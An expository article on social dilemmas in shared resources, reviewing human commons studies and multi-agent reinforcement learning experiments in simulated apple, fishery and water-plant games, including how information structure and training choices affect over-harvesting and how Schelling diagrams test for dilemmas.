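# Social dilemmas among learning agents that share a resource, and how the information they get changes them

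## Shared resources, social dilemmas and learning agents

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. A sea fishery is the usual example, because it is difficult to keep boats off open water and a cod caught by one boat can't be caught by another. Groundwater, pasture, forests and irrigation canals have the same two properties, which Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, uses to classify goods. A fishery differs from food in a shop because it is hard to keep people out, and from a public good such as a weather forecast because one person's use leaves less for others.

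Many such resources renew themselves. In a fishery, the stock is the fish in the water at a given moment, and the regrowth is the fish that breeding adds in each time step. Regrowth depends on how much stock the boats have left. Over-harvesting means taking more than regrowth can replace, so the group ends up with less than it could have had. Programs that learn by trial and error to harvest a simulated resource sometimes learn to exhaust it. Whether they do depends partly on what each program observes and what information the programs send one another.

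### Private gain, shared loss

If ten boats fish one stock, and landing one more tonne today reduces later catches by two tonnes, shared equally among the boats, then the skipper who lands it gains one tonne now and loses 0.2 tonnes later. The skipper has a net gain of 0.8 tonnes, while the fleet has a net loss of one tonne. More generally, if an extra unit is worth *g* to whoever takes it and causes a total loss of *c*, spread evenly over *N* users, taking it benefits the individual when *g* is larger than *c/N* and harms the group when *g* is smaller than *c*. Individual and group interests therefore conflict when *g* is between *c/N* and *c*, a range that widens as *N* grows and disappears when there is only one user.

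A skipper who understands all this still cannot fix the problem alone. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) point out in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that a user who holds back gives up the private gain but still bears a share of the damage everyone else does. Every boat fishing as hard as it can may therefore be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no skipper would gain by being the only one to change strategy. It is also a social dilemma, because all the skippers would be better off if they all held back.

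*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) is the best-known version of this reasoning. A herdsman who adds an animal to an open pasture gains nearly +1, because he keeps all the proceeds from its sale, but loses only a fraction of −1, because all the herdsmen share the harm from overgrazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals. Hardin predicted that any commons with free entry would be ruined, and he argued that this was already happening to the oceans. The two remedies he saw were private property where fences are possible and, elsewhere, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and fines.

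### What people do when they can talk

Many communities have managed shared resources without a private owner or a government. Ostrom and colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and kept the few that recorded who the users were, what they did, which rules they followed and how the resource fared. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much, and the other 11 had no organisation. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well. Because the cases were selected for thorough documentation, they don't give a reliable success rate, but a few dozen counterexamples are enough to refute the prediction that users are trapped.

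According to Ostrom, the pessimistic prediction does hold among people who do not know one another, cannot communicate effectively, and so cannot build up agreements, norms and sanctions. In the communities that succeeded, users watched both the resource and one another. One of the seven kinds of rule that the researchers found in the field governs information, including who may communicate with whom and what users must, may or must not reveal.

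Laboratory experiments allow a sharper comparison. In the work that Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, began, each of eight people divided *e* tokens between a safe market, which paid a fixed return *w* per token, and a common pool. If person *i* put $x_i$ tokens into the pool and the group put in *X* altogether, that person earned

$$u_i = w(e - x_i) + \frac{x_i}{X}\,F(X),$$

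where *F(X)* is the pool's total payout. The payout was quadratic, so write it as $aX - bX^2$: each further token lowers the return on all the tokens already there. A little calculus shows what follows. The group earns most at $X = (a-w)/2b$. If each person instead maximises their own earnings, taking the others' choices as given, the total comes to $\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{a-w}{b}$, which is larger by a factor of $2N/(N+1)$. One user alone does not overuse the pool. For eight users the factor is 16/9, and those are the numbers in the experiment: 36 tokens at the group's best, 64 at the Nash equilibrium. By the same algebra the group at 64 tokens keeps only about 40 percent of the surplus over the safe market that it could have had.

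People who decided in isolation did worse still and put in more than 64. After ten rounds, the experimenters let some groups talk face to face before each person returned to a terminal and chose in private. Nobody could enforce a promise, so standard theory predicted no change. Ostrom reports that joint returns rose a great deal, although participants saw only the group total after each round and could scold cheaters only without knowing who they were. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines reached 90 percent of the optimum after subtracting the cost of the fines.

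Unlike that pool, which starts afresh every round, the resource in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) shrinks and recovers. Groups of five, 165 people in all, moved figures around a grid on a screen to collect tokens worth two cents each. Tokens regrew at a rate that depended on how many were left. A group that took everything at once got little more than the 210 tokens it started with, while one that kept the grid half full until near the end of a four-minute period could collect about 665. Groups that began without any means of talking or punishing emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods.

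Text chat before a period raised the group's harvest by about 92 tokens, from a baseline of roughly 298. Without chat, the option of paying to fine someone raised it by about 4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Janssen and colleagues suggest this is because a person who is fined without an explanation cannot tell whether the offence was taking too much, moving too fast or standing in the wrong place. In the chats, people mostly agreed on when and where to harvest, and a common plan was for nobody to harvest for a fixed time. Groups that had chatted in the first three periods also kept their earnings up after the chat was switched off. The experiment does not separate the possible reasons that Janssen and colleagues list for the effect of chat: a better understanding of the resource, changed expectations of the others, coordinated strategies, and peer pressure or group feeling.

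### Agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward over time. A policy is a rule, often partly random, for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Later rewards usually count for less, with each step of delay multiplying their value by a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Researchers model several agents learning in one environment as a Markov game. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the number and locations of fish. All the agents act, their joint action determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness, and each agent receives its own reward. Under partial observation, an agent sees only some function of the state, such as the fish within range of its own sonar. Such agents often need memory, because what they saw earlier may be relevant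 to what they cannot see now. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes recurrent neural networks as a common way to provide it. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can raise its long-run reward by switching policies while the others keep theirs.

Learning is not guaranteed to reach such a point. An independent learner uses only its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Because those agents are also learning, its best response can change over time. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that independent learners can fail to converge for this reason, though they often do passably in practice. A trained group that empties its resource may therefore have a bad incentive or may have learned badly. Training an agent alone helps check whether it can learn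 the task. Perolat and colleagues did this in a game of harvesting apples that regrow only near other apples, and the lone agent learned to harvest sustainably. Groups of the same kind of agent stripped the map during a long stretch of training. The agent could therefore learn the task, and the presence of other agents caused the problem, either through the incentives or by making learning harder.

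In the textbook social dilemma, each party makes a single choice between cooperating and defecting. People who share a fishery don't face such a simple choice. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argue that cooperation is a property of policies, the courses of behaviour that agents learn. On their account, cooperation takes time and comes in degrees, and each party acts on partial information, including some about what the other has begun to do. They call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma when it has cooperative and uncooperative policies whose payoffs are related in the same way as those of the two moves in the textbook game.

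Two sequential dilemmas can look the same when reduced to one-off choices, yet lead learning agents to behave differently. Leibo and colleagues built a game called Gathering, in which two players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out with a beam, and one called Wolfpack, in which two wolves get a larger reward for catching prey together. When reduced to a table of payoffs, both contained the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting brings a higher reward whatever the other player does. Yet giving the agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone, so the extra capacity went to learning the harder behaviour in each game. Agents that gave more weight to future reward defected more readily in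 both games. Games of this kind are still used for testing, for instance in the evaluation suite *SocialJax* (2025).

In a fishery, restraint is partly a skill. Each agent has to learn when, where and for how long to stop fishing while the other agents are changing their habits.

### Information structure, and three ways it can help

The information structure of such a system is what each agent observes, what agents send one another, and along which links. Control theorists have studied since the 1970s how the distribution of information among decision-makers affects the difficulty of a control problem, and Altabaa and Yang (2024) applied this idea to learning in *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning*. They proved an upper bound on how much experience a learning algorithm needs, and the bound depends on the information structure. They also distinguish the information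 available to an agent when it acts from the information available to the learning algorithm during training. A designer can choose the two independently, for instance by using a log of every boat's catch in training but hiding it from the agents when they fish.

Zhang, Yang and Başar describe three common arrangements for learning agents. A central controller may collect all the agents' observations and even design their policies, agents may exchange information with their neighbours in a network, or each agent may rely on its own observations. With exchange between neighbours, learning can be proved to converge in some settings where independent learning may not. A central controller helps greatly when all agents share one goal, but much less when their goals conflict, as they do in a commons.

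Suppose, then, that a designer adds some piece of information and over-harvesting falls. There are three different things that may have happened.

The information may have changed each skipper's best response to the other boats' policies, even though the price of fish is the same. If every skipper can see how much each boat landed, the others can respond to one who overfishes by fishing harder themselves or by excluding that skipper, so overfishing in one season reduces the skipper's later earnings.

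It may have helped the agents coordinate. Ten skippers may all be content to fish every second day and still ruin the plan by all choosing the same days. They can solve this with a calendar, which involves no information about the fish and no punishment. Once they have settled the turns, keeping to them may even be in each skipper's own interest.

Information about the stock may instead have helped the agents learn. When the stock collapses, an agent that cannot see it stops receiving rewards for no visible reason, while an agent with a reading of the stock can connect the collapse to the heavy catches before it. In that case, the incentives and the best policy have not changed, but training now finds that policy. Better learning does not necessarily protect the fish, however, because agents that learn faster may just become better at depleting them, as the larger networks in Gathering became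 better at aiming.

These explanations call for different remedies, so it matters which one applies. If an agent could still gain by switching to a greedier policy while the others keep theirs, the information has not removed the temptation, even if it improved the harvest. If the agents stay restrained when the designer removes the information after training, they no longer need it to act, and it more likely worked by helping them learn. The groups that stayed careful after their chat ended would pass this second test, but the result is weaker evidence in their case because people can remember agreements as well as facts about regrowth.

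### The question for engineered systems

In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) simulated four controllers that draw water from one treatment plant, each opening or closing a valve to supply its own sector of society. They found that the equilibria that arise depend on the information structure. They studied engineered agents in their own right, with limits on memory, computation and communication bandwidth, and distinguished this from earlier research that had used learning agents as stand-ins for people.

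There are good reasons not to assume that results about people apply directly to learning agents. Janssen, in *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*, lists trust, conditional cooperation, concern for others, social norms and reputation among the things a theory of human users has to include. A valve controller that starts training from scratch has none of these. It has no moral motive to keep a promise, and a message from its neighbour is a string of numbers that has no meaning to it until it learns to use the message during training. By default, it is close to the isolated, anonymous user for whom Ostrom found the gloomy prediction roughly right.

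The designer of a water system can control things that a fishing village cannot. Pretorius and colleagues could decide which controllers were linked and what information they exchanged, and could add a fraction of the neighbours' reward to each controller's own. That fraction, the neighbour reward weight, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Changing the weight alters a controller's objective even if the information it receives stays the same, so a comparison of information structures has to hold it fixed.

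## Building a shared resource and training agents to harvest it

The first choice in simulating a shared resource is how it regrows, because that determines how much agents can gain by holding back. In the water plant that Pretorius and colleagues built, a constant amount *c* flows in at each time step, regardless of how much water the plant holds. The plant starts with 0.5 units, and each of the four controllers draws 0.025 units per step while its valve is open. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the water runs out first. If *c* is 0.05 and all four valves stay open, the plant loses a net 0.05 units per step and runs dry after ten steps, having delivered one unit of water. If only two are open at a time, inflow matches outflow, and the plant can deliver 50 units in a full episode.

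That loss comes entirely from the rule that ends the episode when the plant is empty. If the simulation continued, the controllers could keep sharing the inflow and would deliver 50.5 units in total. A nearly empty plant refills as fast as a nearly full one, so stored water protects against running dry but does not produce more water.

Fish and other living resources reproduce, so a simulation of one needs a rule that makes regrowth depend on the remaining stock. In the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, each empty site grows a new apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby.

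| Apples within two squares of the empty site | Chance of a new apple per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

In a patch of five sites laid out as a plus sign, each site is within two squares of all the others. A harvester who always leaves three apples has two empty sites, each refilling with probability 0.05, and so gets 0.1 new apples per step, or about 100 in an episode of 1,000 steps. Leaving only one apple yields 0.04 per step, and taking all five stops regrowth permanently. Leaving four yields 0.05, because only one site is free to regrow, so under this rule it is worth keeping a high stock, but not the highest possible one.

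A lone agent has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) points out that an agent harvesting alongside others does have a reason to take it earlier, because another agent may take it first. The reward for sparing an apple also arrives late. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Perolat and colleagues used by default, a reward 100 steps away is worth 37 percent of an immediate one. With a factor of 0.9, it would be worth almost nothing, and even a lone agent would have little reason to spare the last apple.

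Apples regrow more slowly in later versions of the game. Both *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* and *SocialJax* set the probability of regrowth per step at 0.001 with one apple nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.025 with three or more. With one apple nearby, regrowth therefore takes 1,000 steps on average instead of 100, so harvests from the earlier and later versions are not comparable even though the games look alike.

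### Making ruin possible but avoidable

To test restraint, researchers need a resource that the group can either deplete or sustain. If even the greediest group leaves enough behind, the resource survives without restraint. If the agents' first random moves wipe out the stock, they only ever experience a depleted resource. Perolat and colleagues laid out their main map so that one agent cannot strip it alone, but several harvesting at once easily can.

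In a model without geography, a little algebra does the same job. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, worked out the boundaries for a simulated fishery, which they built to find out whether a signal such as the date helps agents take turns. At each step every boat chooses an effort between 0 and 1. The catch is

$$H_t = \frac{E_t}{2S_{eq}}\,s_t, \quad\text{but never more than } s_t,$$

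where $s_t$ is the stock, $E_t$ is the combined effort of all the boats, and $S_{eq}$ is the level at which the stock settles if nobody fishes. The same effort therefore lands more fish when fish are plentiful. The fish that remain, $x_t = s_t - H_t$, then breed:

$$s_{t+1} = x_t\, e^{\,r(1 - x_t/S_{eq})}.$$

Here *r* is the growth rate. A small remainder grows by a factor of almost $e^r$ in one step, while a remainder of $S_{eq}$ stays the same size.

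Now let all *N* boats fish at full effort, so that $E_t = N$. They take the fraction $N/2S_{eq}$ of whatever is there. If that fraction is one or more, the fish are gone in a single step. Danassis and colleagues call this boundary the limit of immediate depletion:

$$S_{eq} = \frac{N}{2}.$$

If the fraction is smaller than one, some fish survive each step. Once the stock is small, breeding multiplies the survivors by almost $e^r$, so the stock stops shrinking as long as

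$$\left(1 - \frac{N}{2S_{eq}}\right)e^r > 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad S_{eq} > \frac{N e^r}{2(e^r - 1)}.$$

The value on the right is the limit of sustainable harvesting. When $S_{eq}$ is above it, full effort never exhausts the stock. Both limits apply to $S_{eq}$, a fixed property of the fishery, not to the current number of fish. Both grow in proportion to *N*, so a designer who adds boats has to enlarge the fishery by the same proportion to keep scarcity constant.

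With four boats and a growth rate of 1, the limits are 2 and about 3.16. A fishery with $S_{eq} = 2.5$ lies between these limits. If all four boats fish at full effort, they take 80 percent of the stock at every step. Starting from 2.5 units, the stock falls below 0.0001 after 16 steps, which is the level at which Danassis and colleagues end an episode. By then the boats have landed about 3.8 units in total.

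The total catch over an episode is the starting stock plus all the growth, minus whatever remains at the end. The growth from a remainder *x* is $x e^{1-x/S_{eq}} - x$, which peaks at about $0.33\,S_{eq}$ when *x* is about 43 percent of $S_{eq}$. For this fishery, that allows a catch of 0.83 units per step, or roughly 413 units over an episode of 500 steps. The four boats can reach that figure if each fishes at a steady 54 percent effort. If they ruin the fishery, they lose more than 99 percent of the possible catch, and avoiding this requires only that every boat fish moderately.

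Moderate effort can also sustain a fishery when $S_{eq}$ is below the limit of immediate depletion, but learning is risky there because one step of joint full effort ends the episode. Danassis and colleagues trained groups of four without a signal and found that survival changed abruptly with $S_{eq}$. The fish lasted an average of 6.5 steps when $S_{eq}$ was about 1.27, but 463 out of 500 steps when it was about 1.58, still below the limit of 2.

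### Independent learners with a time-out beam

Perolat and colleagues put their agents on a walled grid with clusters of apples. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. At each step it can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a "time-out beam" five squares wide. An agent caught in the beam leaves the game for 25 steps and cannot harvest during that time. A hit earns neither agent any points, and the shooter spends time aiming.

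The agents are independent learners that use the deep Q-network algorithm, or DQN. Each has its own small neural network, which estimates the discounted future reward of every action from what the agent currently sees. During training, the share of moves the agent makes at random falls from all of them to a tenth. On the rest, it takes the action with the highest estimate. The network has no memory, and every other agent appears in the same red, so an agent cannot tell which neighbour shot it or stripped the last patch, and cannot single out the offender later.

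No single number describes how such a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four. For *N* agents over an episode of *T* steps, let $R^i$ be the total reward of agent *i*, let $t^i$ be the average step at which it collects an apple, and let $I^i_t$ be 1 while it is in time-out and 0 otherwise. Averaged over episodes, the measures are:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} R^i \qquad\qquad \text{equality} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

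$$\text{sustainability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i \qquad\qquad \text{peace} = \frac{NT - \sum_i \sum_t I^i_t}{T}$$

Efficiency is the number of apples the group collects per step. Equality is 1 when all agents harvest the same amount and 1/*N* when one agent takes everything. Sustainability is about 500 for a steady harvest over 1,000 steps and drops when agents collect most of their apples early. Peace is the average number of agents in play.

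Each of these measures can mislead when read alone. Sustainability depends only on when apples are picked, so a group that picks one apple every hundred steps scores as well as one that picks fifty in the same time. The number of apples left on the map, which *SocialJax* counts, can be high because agents pick too few. In *SocialJax*, agents trained with a penalty for earning a lot relative to the others left about 38 apples on the open map, against 24 for agents that shared one common reward. But they harvested only about 255 apples, against 420, because they held back from apples they could safely have picked.

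The definitions also vary between papers. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach et al., 2026) divides peace by *N*, making it a proportion. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) reports the average harvest per agent over a whole episode instead of the group's harvest per step.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

In the first of three training phases, which lasted until about episode 900, apples stayed plentiful. The agents began by wandering at random and eating whatever apples they ran into, which alone brought efficiency close to its peak. They gradually learned to head for dense clusters. They also learned that firing the beam brought no benefit and stopped doing it, so peace rose, but sustainability was already falling.

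After about episode 900, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map before the apples could regrow. At the worst point, no apples were left about halfway through an episode, and the group collected less than half as many as it had at the start of training, when the agents moved at random. Every agent had become more skilled but collected fewer apples, so rising skill is a poor measure of how well a group is doing.

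The recovery began at about episode 1,500, when the agents learned that shooting a rival while apples are scarce leaves more for the shooter. They then gradually began to shoot when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

Fighting helped because it left fewer agents harvesting at once, which lets the apples recover even if every agent in play picks as fast as it can. Suppose each of twelve agents plays for 50 steps on average before a beam hits it and removes it for 25 steps. Each agent is then away a third of the time, so on average only eight are harvesting at any moment.

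A run without the beam supports this explanation. When agents could not remove each other, sustainability ended considerably lower, and they often exhausted the apples before the episode was over. If the agents had learned to restrain themselves, taking away the beam should have made little difference. They had instead learned to keep part of the group out of play, which a designer who saw only the efficiency curve would mistake for restraint. The equivalent in a water system would be to save the reservoir by repeatedly cutting off districts.

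The recovery is also less dependable than the collapse. Caftory and colleagues reproduced both with DQN. They then trained independent learners with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts each policy in small steps using recent experience. Those groups collapsed and never recovered under any of the training settings tried. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once everyone is greedy, an algorithm that learns only from recent experience has only greedy behaviour to learn from. DQN also stores older experience, which may help its agents recover, although the comparison does not isolate that cause.

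Wu trained ten DQN agents with the beam, in ten separate runs, and also reports no recovery. The average harvest per agent peaked near 67 apples early in training, then declined to about 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Training lasted more than 5,000 episodes, well beyond the point where the groups in the 2017 study began to recover. Using DQN and providing a beam is evidently not enough to produce the recovery.

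### Territories and unequal shares

An agent can use the beam to defend a territory as well as to thin out a crowd. Perolat and colleagues ran a version in which only one of twelve agents could fire it. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others away and harvested sustainably there. The other eleven depleted the rest of the map and earned less. The agent with the beam was nearly in the position of a lone harvester, because an apple it left unpicked would probably still be there for it to harvest later.

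Next, the researchers gave the beam to all twelve agents and varied how easy it was to guard a territory. The first map had walled regions with a single entrance each, the second had the same regions with two extra entrances, and the third had the same apples but no interior walls. The fourth had single-entrance regions, but the apples in one of them stood closer together and so regrew faster. Inequality was higher where agents could easily keep others out.

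The agent that harvested most in the first 1,000 episodes did not always stay ahead. On the basic map with single entrances, its lead was large but eventually faded. On the map with one richer region, the other agents never caught up. On the maps with extra entrances or no walls, an early lead gave no lasting advantage.

All agents in these experiments used the same algorithm and had the same abilities, so the lasting differences came from which agents happened to learn to exclude others first, and where. These agents had in effect used force to create private property, one of the two remedies Hardin proposed. This preserved the apples, but it had a downside that appears only in the equality and peace measures.

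### Telling a dilemma from poor learning

The first check on whether a collapse comes from a dilemma or from poor learning is to train an agent alone. This is informative only if a lone agent can ruin the resource. A lone agent could not have done so on the large map in the 2017 study, so Perolat and colleagues ran this control on a small map, where even a player moving at random sometimes eats every apple. The agent's route was close to the best possible. This result shows that DQN can learn to leave apples uneaten, but the size of the larger map may have added difficulties of its own.

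Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, made the control more systematic. They tuned the learning settings on a one-player version, where the best settings are clearly those that earn the highest reward. They then trained one agent in the harsher apple game and added more, one at a time. A single agent achieved the largest total harvest. Groups of two to four kept up good harvests in all five runs, each with a different random seed, and groups of five to seven collapsed.

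The pattern is consistent with each agent bearing a smaller share of the damage as the group grows. But Willis and colleagues added agents to a map of fixed size, so the group's capacity to strip it grew too. In a further experiment that gives better evidence about learning, they started seven agents from policies learned alone. The group still failed to harvest well when each agent was rewarded only for its own apples, so ignorance of how apples regrow cannot explain the failure.

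Another check is to train the same group of agents on one common reward. This removes the conflict of interest, so the harvest gives a rough idea of what the algorithm can achieve on that map. On the open map in *SocialJax*, PPO agents collected 67 apples when each was trained on its own reward and 420 when they shared one. The algorithm was able to find a much better joint policy, which suggests that the incentives caused the lower harvest.

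The common-reward figure is only a lower bound on what is possible, because an agent with a shared reward has trouble working out which of its own actions helped. Willis and colleagues found that their seven agents with fully shared rewards harvested less than one agent on its own. All seven would have earned more if one had followed the policy it learned alone while the other six stood idle in a corner. That part of the shortfall comes from poor coordination, because agents with a common reward gain nothing from greed.

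The best benchmark is the harvest that a planner with full control would achieve, when it can be derived. For the fishery, Danassis and colleagues derive a plan for a single owner that switches between full effort and none, though the switching times have no simple formula. Their condition for choosing the effort depends on how the price of a caught fish compares with the value of leaving it in the water. When the two are equal, their formula gives full effort, but any effort satisfies the condition equally well, as in the steady moderate plan described above. The total catch cannot exceed the starting stock plus the largest possible growth at every step, so no schedule can beat the steady plan by more than about one starting stock.

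That makes the trained groups easy to grade. The table below covers fisheries at 80 percent of the limit of sustainable harvesting, where full effort would destroy the stock. It compares the catch from the steady plan with the catches that Danassis and colleagues report for agents without a signal.

| Boats | Catch by trained agents over 500 steps | Catch from the steady plan | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
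| 2 | 176 | 209 | 84% |
| 4 | 201 | 418 | 48% |
| 8 | 200 | 836 | 24% |
| 16 | 248 | 1,672 | 15% |

All four groups kept the fishery going for the full 500 steps, so all four would pass a test that checked only for survival. But sixteen boats caught only about 40 percent more in total than two boats did, even though their fishery was eight times as large. Scarcity per boat is the same in every row, so group size is not confounded with the capacity to damage the fishery.

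The gap has two possible causes, which we can't separate using the table alone. Boats in a larger fleet have a stronger incentive to overfish, and they also have a harder time learning, because each boat's results depend more on other boats that are changing their behaviour. Training a lone boat in the same fishery would help separate these causes, but the smallest group in the study had two boats.

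In a more generous fishery, at 120 percent of the limit, the trained behaviour is easier to interpret. Four boats over-harvested, although the stock was never in danger. They landed 524 units, almost the 532 that constant full effort would bring, while a steady 82 percent effort would have brought about 627.

A single run is too little evidence for any of these comparisons. When Willis and colleagues let each of their seven agents keep 46 percent of its own reward and give away the rest, the average harvest over five runs was 208 apples, with a standard deviation of 231. A spread that wide suggests that some runs had recovered while others remained collapsed, in which case the average is not typical of either group.

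The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the seed. Caftory and colleagues found that DQN recovered from the collapse in the apple game but PPO did not. In the fishery, Danassis and colleagues found sustainable policies with PPO, over eight repetitions of each setting, while another common algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, failed at every level of scarcity they tried. A researcher who used only PPO in the apple game, or only deep deterministic policy gradient in the fishery, could have concluded that the resource could not be sustained.

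Willis and colleagues also found that one game, Externality Mushrooms, is not a dilemma, although it looks like one. A red mushroom gives one point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives two points divided among all five agents. Agents trained together from scratch ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little, as selfish agents in a dilemma would. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones later gains from the green ones its neighbours eat. The red-eaters could therefore have raised their own rewards by switching to green, even under the same reward rules. Agents that started training alone and gained companions one by one learned to do this and harvested more, but making agents share rewards did not improve the harvest.

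## Testing whether the trained agents face a social dilemma

Training an agent alone, or training a group on one common reward, gives only indirect evidence about why a resource collapsed. A more direct test starts with a trained group in which every agent holds back. The researcher replaces one agent with a greedy one and checks whether the greedy agent earns more than the one it replaced. If it does, and if a group of greedy agents earns less than a group that holds back, the agents face a social dilemma.

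A Markov game allows too many policies to try them all, so researchers choose two kinds of trained policy, call one cooperating and the other defecting, and treat the choice between them as a single move. The result is an empirical game, a small game whose payoffs they measure by running the trained policies together.

### From trained policies to a diagram

For the water plant, Pretorius and colleagues went through these steps:

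1. They trained groups of four controllers at seven inflow rates, from 0.1 units per step down to 0.03. Four open valves draw 0.1 units per step, so at the highest rate nobody has to hold back. At the lowest, the valves have to stay closed about 70 percent of the time.
2. They measured each policy's restraint, the share of time it kept its valve closed. They labelled policies below 25 percent as defecting and policies above 35 percent as cooperating, and gave no label to those in between.
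3. They ran mixed groups of labelled policies for 100 steps at an inflow of 0.055.
4. They averaged the payoffs of cooperators and of defectors separately, for each number of cooperators.
5. They plotted both averages against the number of cooperators. Such a plot is a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling.
6. They checked whether the payoffs met three conditions for a social dilemma.

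Researchers have also produced the two kinds of policy without changing the inflow. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) prevented some agents in an apple game from picking apples in sparse areas. This makes it certain which agents are cooperators, but it doesn't show that agents would learn such restraint unaided. Willis and colleagues changed the rewards instead. They trained defectors on their own rewards alone, and had cooperators share part of what they earned during training. *SocialJax* also uses Schelling diagrams to check that the games in its suite are dilemmas.

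Scarcity led to cooperation at the water plant, but it can also lead to aggression. In Gathering, where players can knock each other out with a beam, Leibo and colleagues obtained aggressive policies when apples were scarce and peaceful ones when they were plentiful. A valve controller can't remove a rival, so when water is short it can only hold back or help run the plant dry. Researchers therefore have to look at what a policy does before labelling it cooperative or aggressive, for instance by counting how often it fires the beam.

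### The three conditions

Let $R_c(n)$ be the average payoff of a cooperator, and $R_d(n)$ that of a defector, in a group where *n* of the *N* agents cooperate. Hughes and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two sets of policies, one cooperating and one defecting, that have no policy in common and whose payoffs meet three conditions. If *n* counts all the cooperators in the group, the conditions are:

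1. Agents earn more when all cooperate than when all defect: $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$.
2. A cooperator earns more when all cooperate than when it is the only one: $R_c(N) > R_c(1)$.
3. Over some range of *n*, an agent earns more by defecting than by cooperating: $R_d(n-1) > R_c(n)$.

The third condition compares what an agent earns by cooperating and by defecting when *n* − 1 other agents cooperate. If it cooperates, there are *n* cooperators and it earns $R_c(n)$. If it defects, there are *n* − 1 cooperators and it earns $R_d(n-1)$.

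Hughes and colleagues use "fear" for the case where an agent earns more by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate, and "greed" for the case where it earns more by defecting when most others cooperate. A dilemma requires at least one of the two. The terms come from Leibo and colleagues, who defined them for two players. In their definition, fear means that defecting earns more than cooperating against a defector, and greed means that it earns more against a cooperator. Pretorius and colleagues merged the two into a single condition because they thought the names attributed human motives to a control system.

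Leibo and colleagues also required two cooperators to earn more together than a cooperator and a defector. The definition for larger groups drops this requirement, so it allows dilemmas in which the group earns most when some members defect.

An invented example with four boats illustrates the conditions. If all four cooperate, each lands 8 tonnes. A boat that defects takes 3 extra tonnes, but its overfishing reduces every boat's catch, including its own, by 2 tonnes.

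| Other boats that cooperate | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $R_c(1)$ = 2 | $R_d(0)$ = 3 |
| 1 | $R_c(2)$ = 4 | $R_d(1)$ = 5 |
| 2 | $R_c(3)$ = 6 | $R_d(2)$ = 7 |
| 3 | $R_c(4)$ = 8 | $R_d(3)$ = 9 |

A skipper lands one tonne more by defecting, whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium is for all four to defect and land 3 tonnes each. All three conditions hold, because 8 is more than 3, 8 is more than 2, and defecting lands more fish in every row.

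If the last payoff were 7 instead of 9, perhaps because the harbour fines a boat that overfishes while all the others hold back, a skipper would do best to cooperate when the other three do. Universal cooperation would then be a Nash equilibrium. The game would still meet all three conditions, because defecting would give the higher payoff in the other three rows and universal defection would still be an equilibrium. This fits Pretorius and colleagues' description of a dilemma as a system with at least one inefficient equilibrium.

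The designer of this second fishery has an easier job, because no boat gains by defecting once all four cooperate. The designer only has to get them to cooperate at the same time. But if one boat defects by mistake and keeps doing so, cooperation can break down, because each of the other three can then raise its catch from 6 tonnes to 7 by defecting as well.

Other payoffs for defecting give other results, with the cooperators' payoffs unchanged:

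| Payoffs from defecting when 0, 1, 2 and 3 others cooperate | When defecting pays | Cooperators at equilibrium | Meets all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | always | 0 | yes |
| 3, 5, 7, 7 | unless all the others cooperate | 0 or 4 | yes |
| 1, 3, 7, 9 | when 2 or 3 others cooperate | 2 | yes |
| 1, 5, 5, 7 | only when 1 other cooperates | 1 or 4 | no |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | never | 4 | no |

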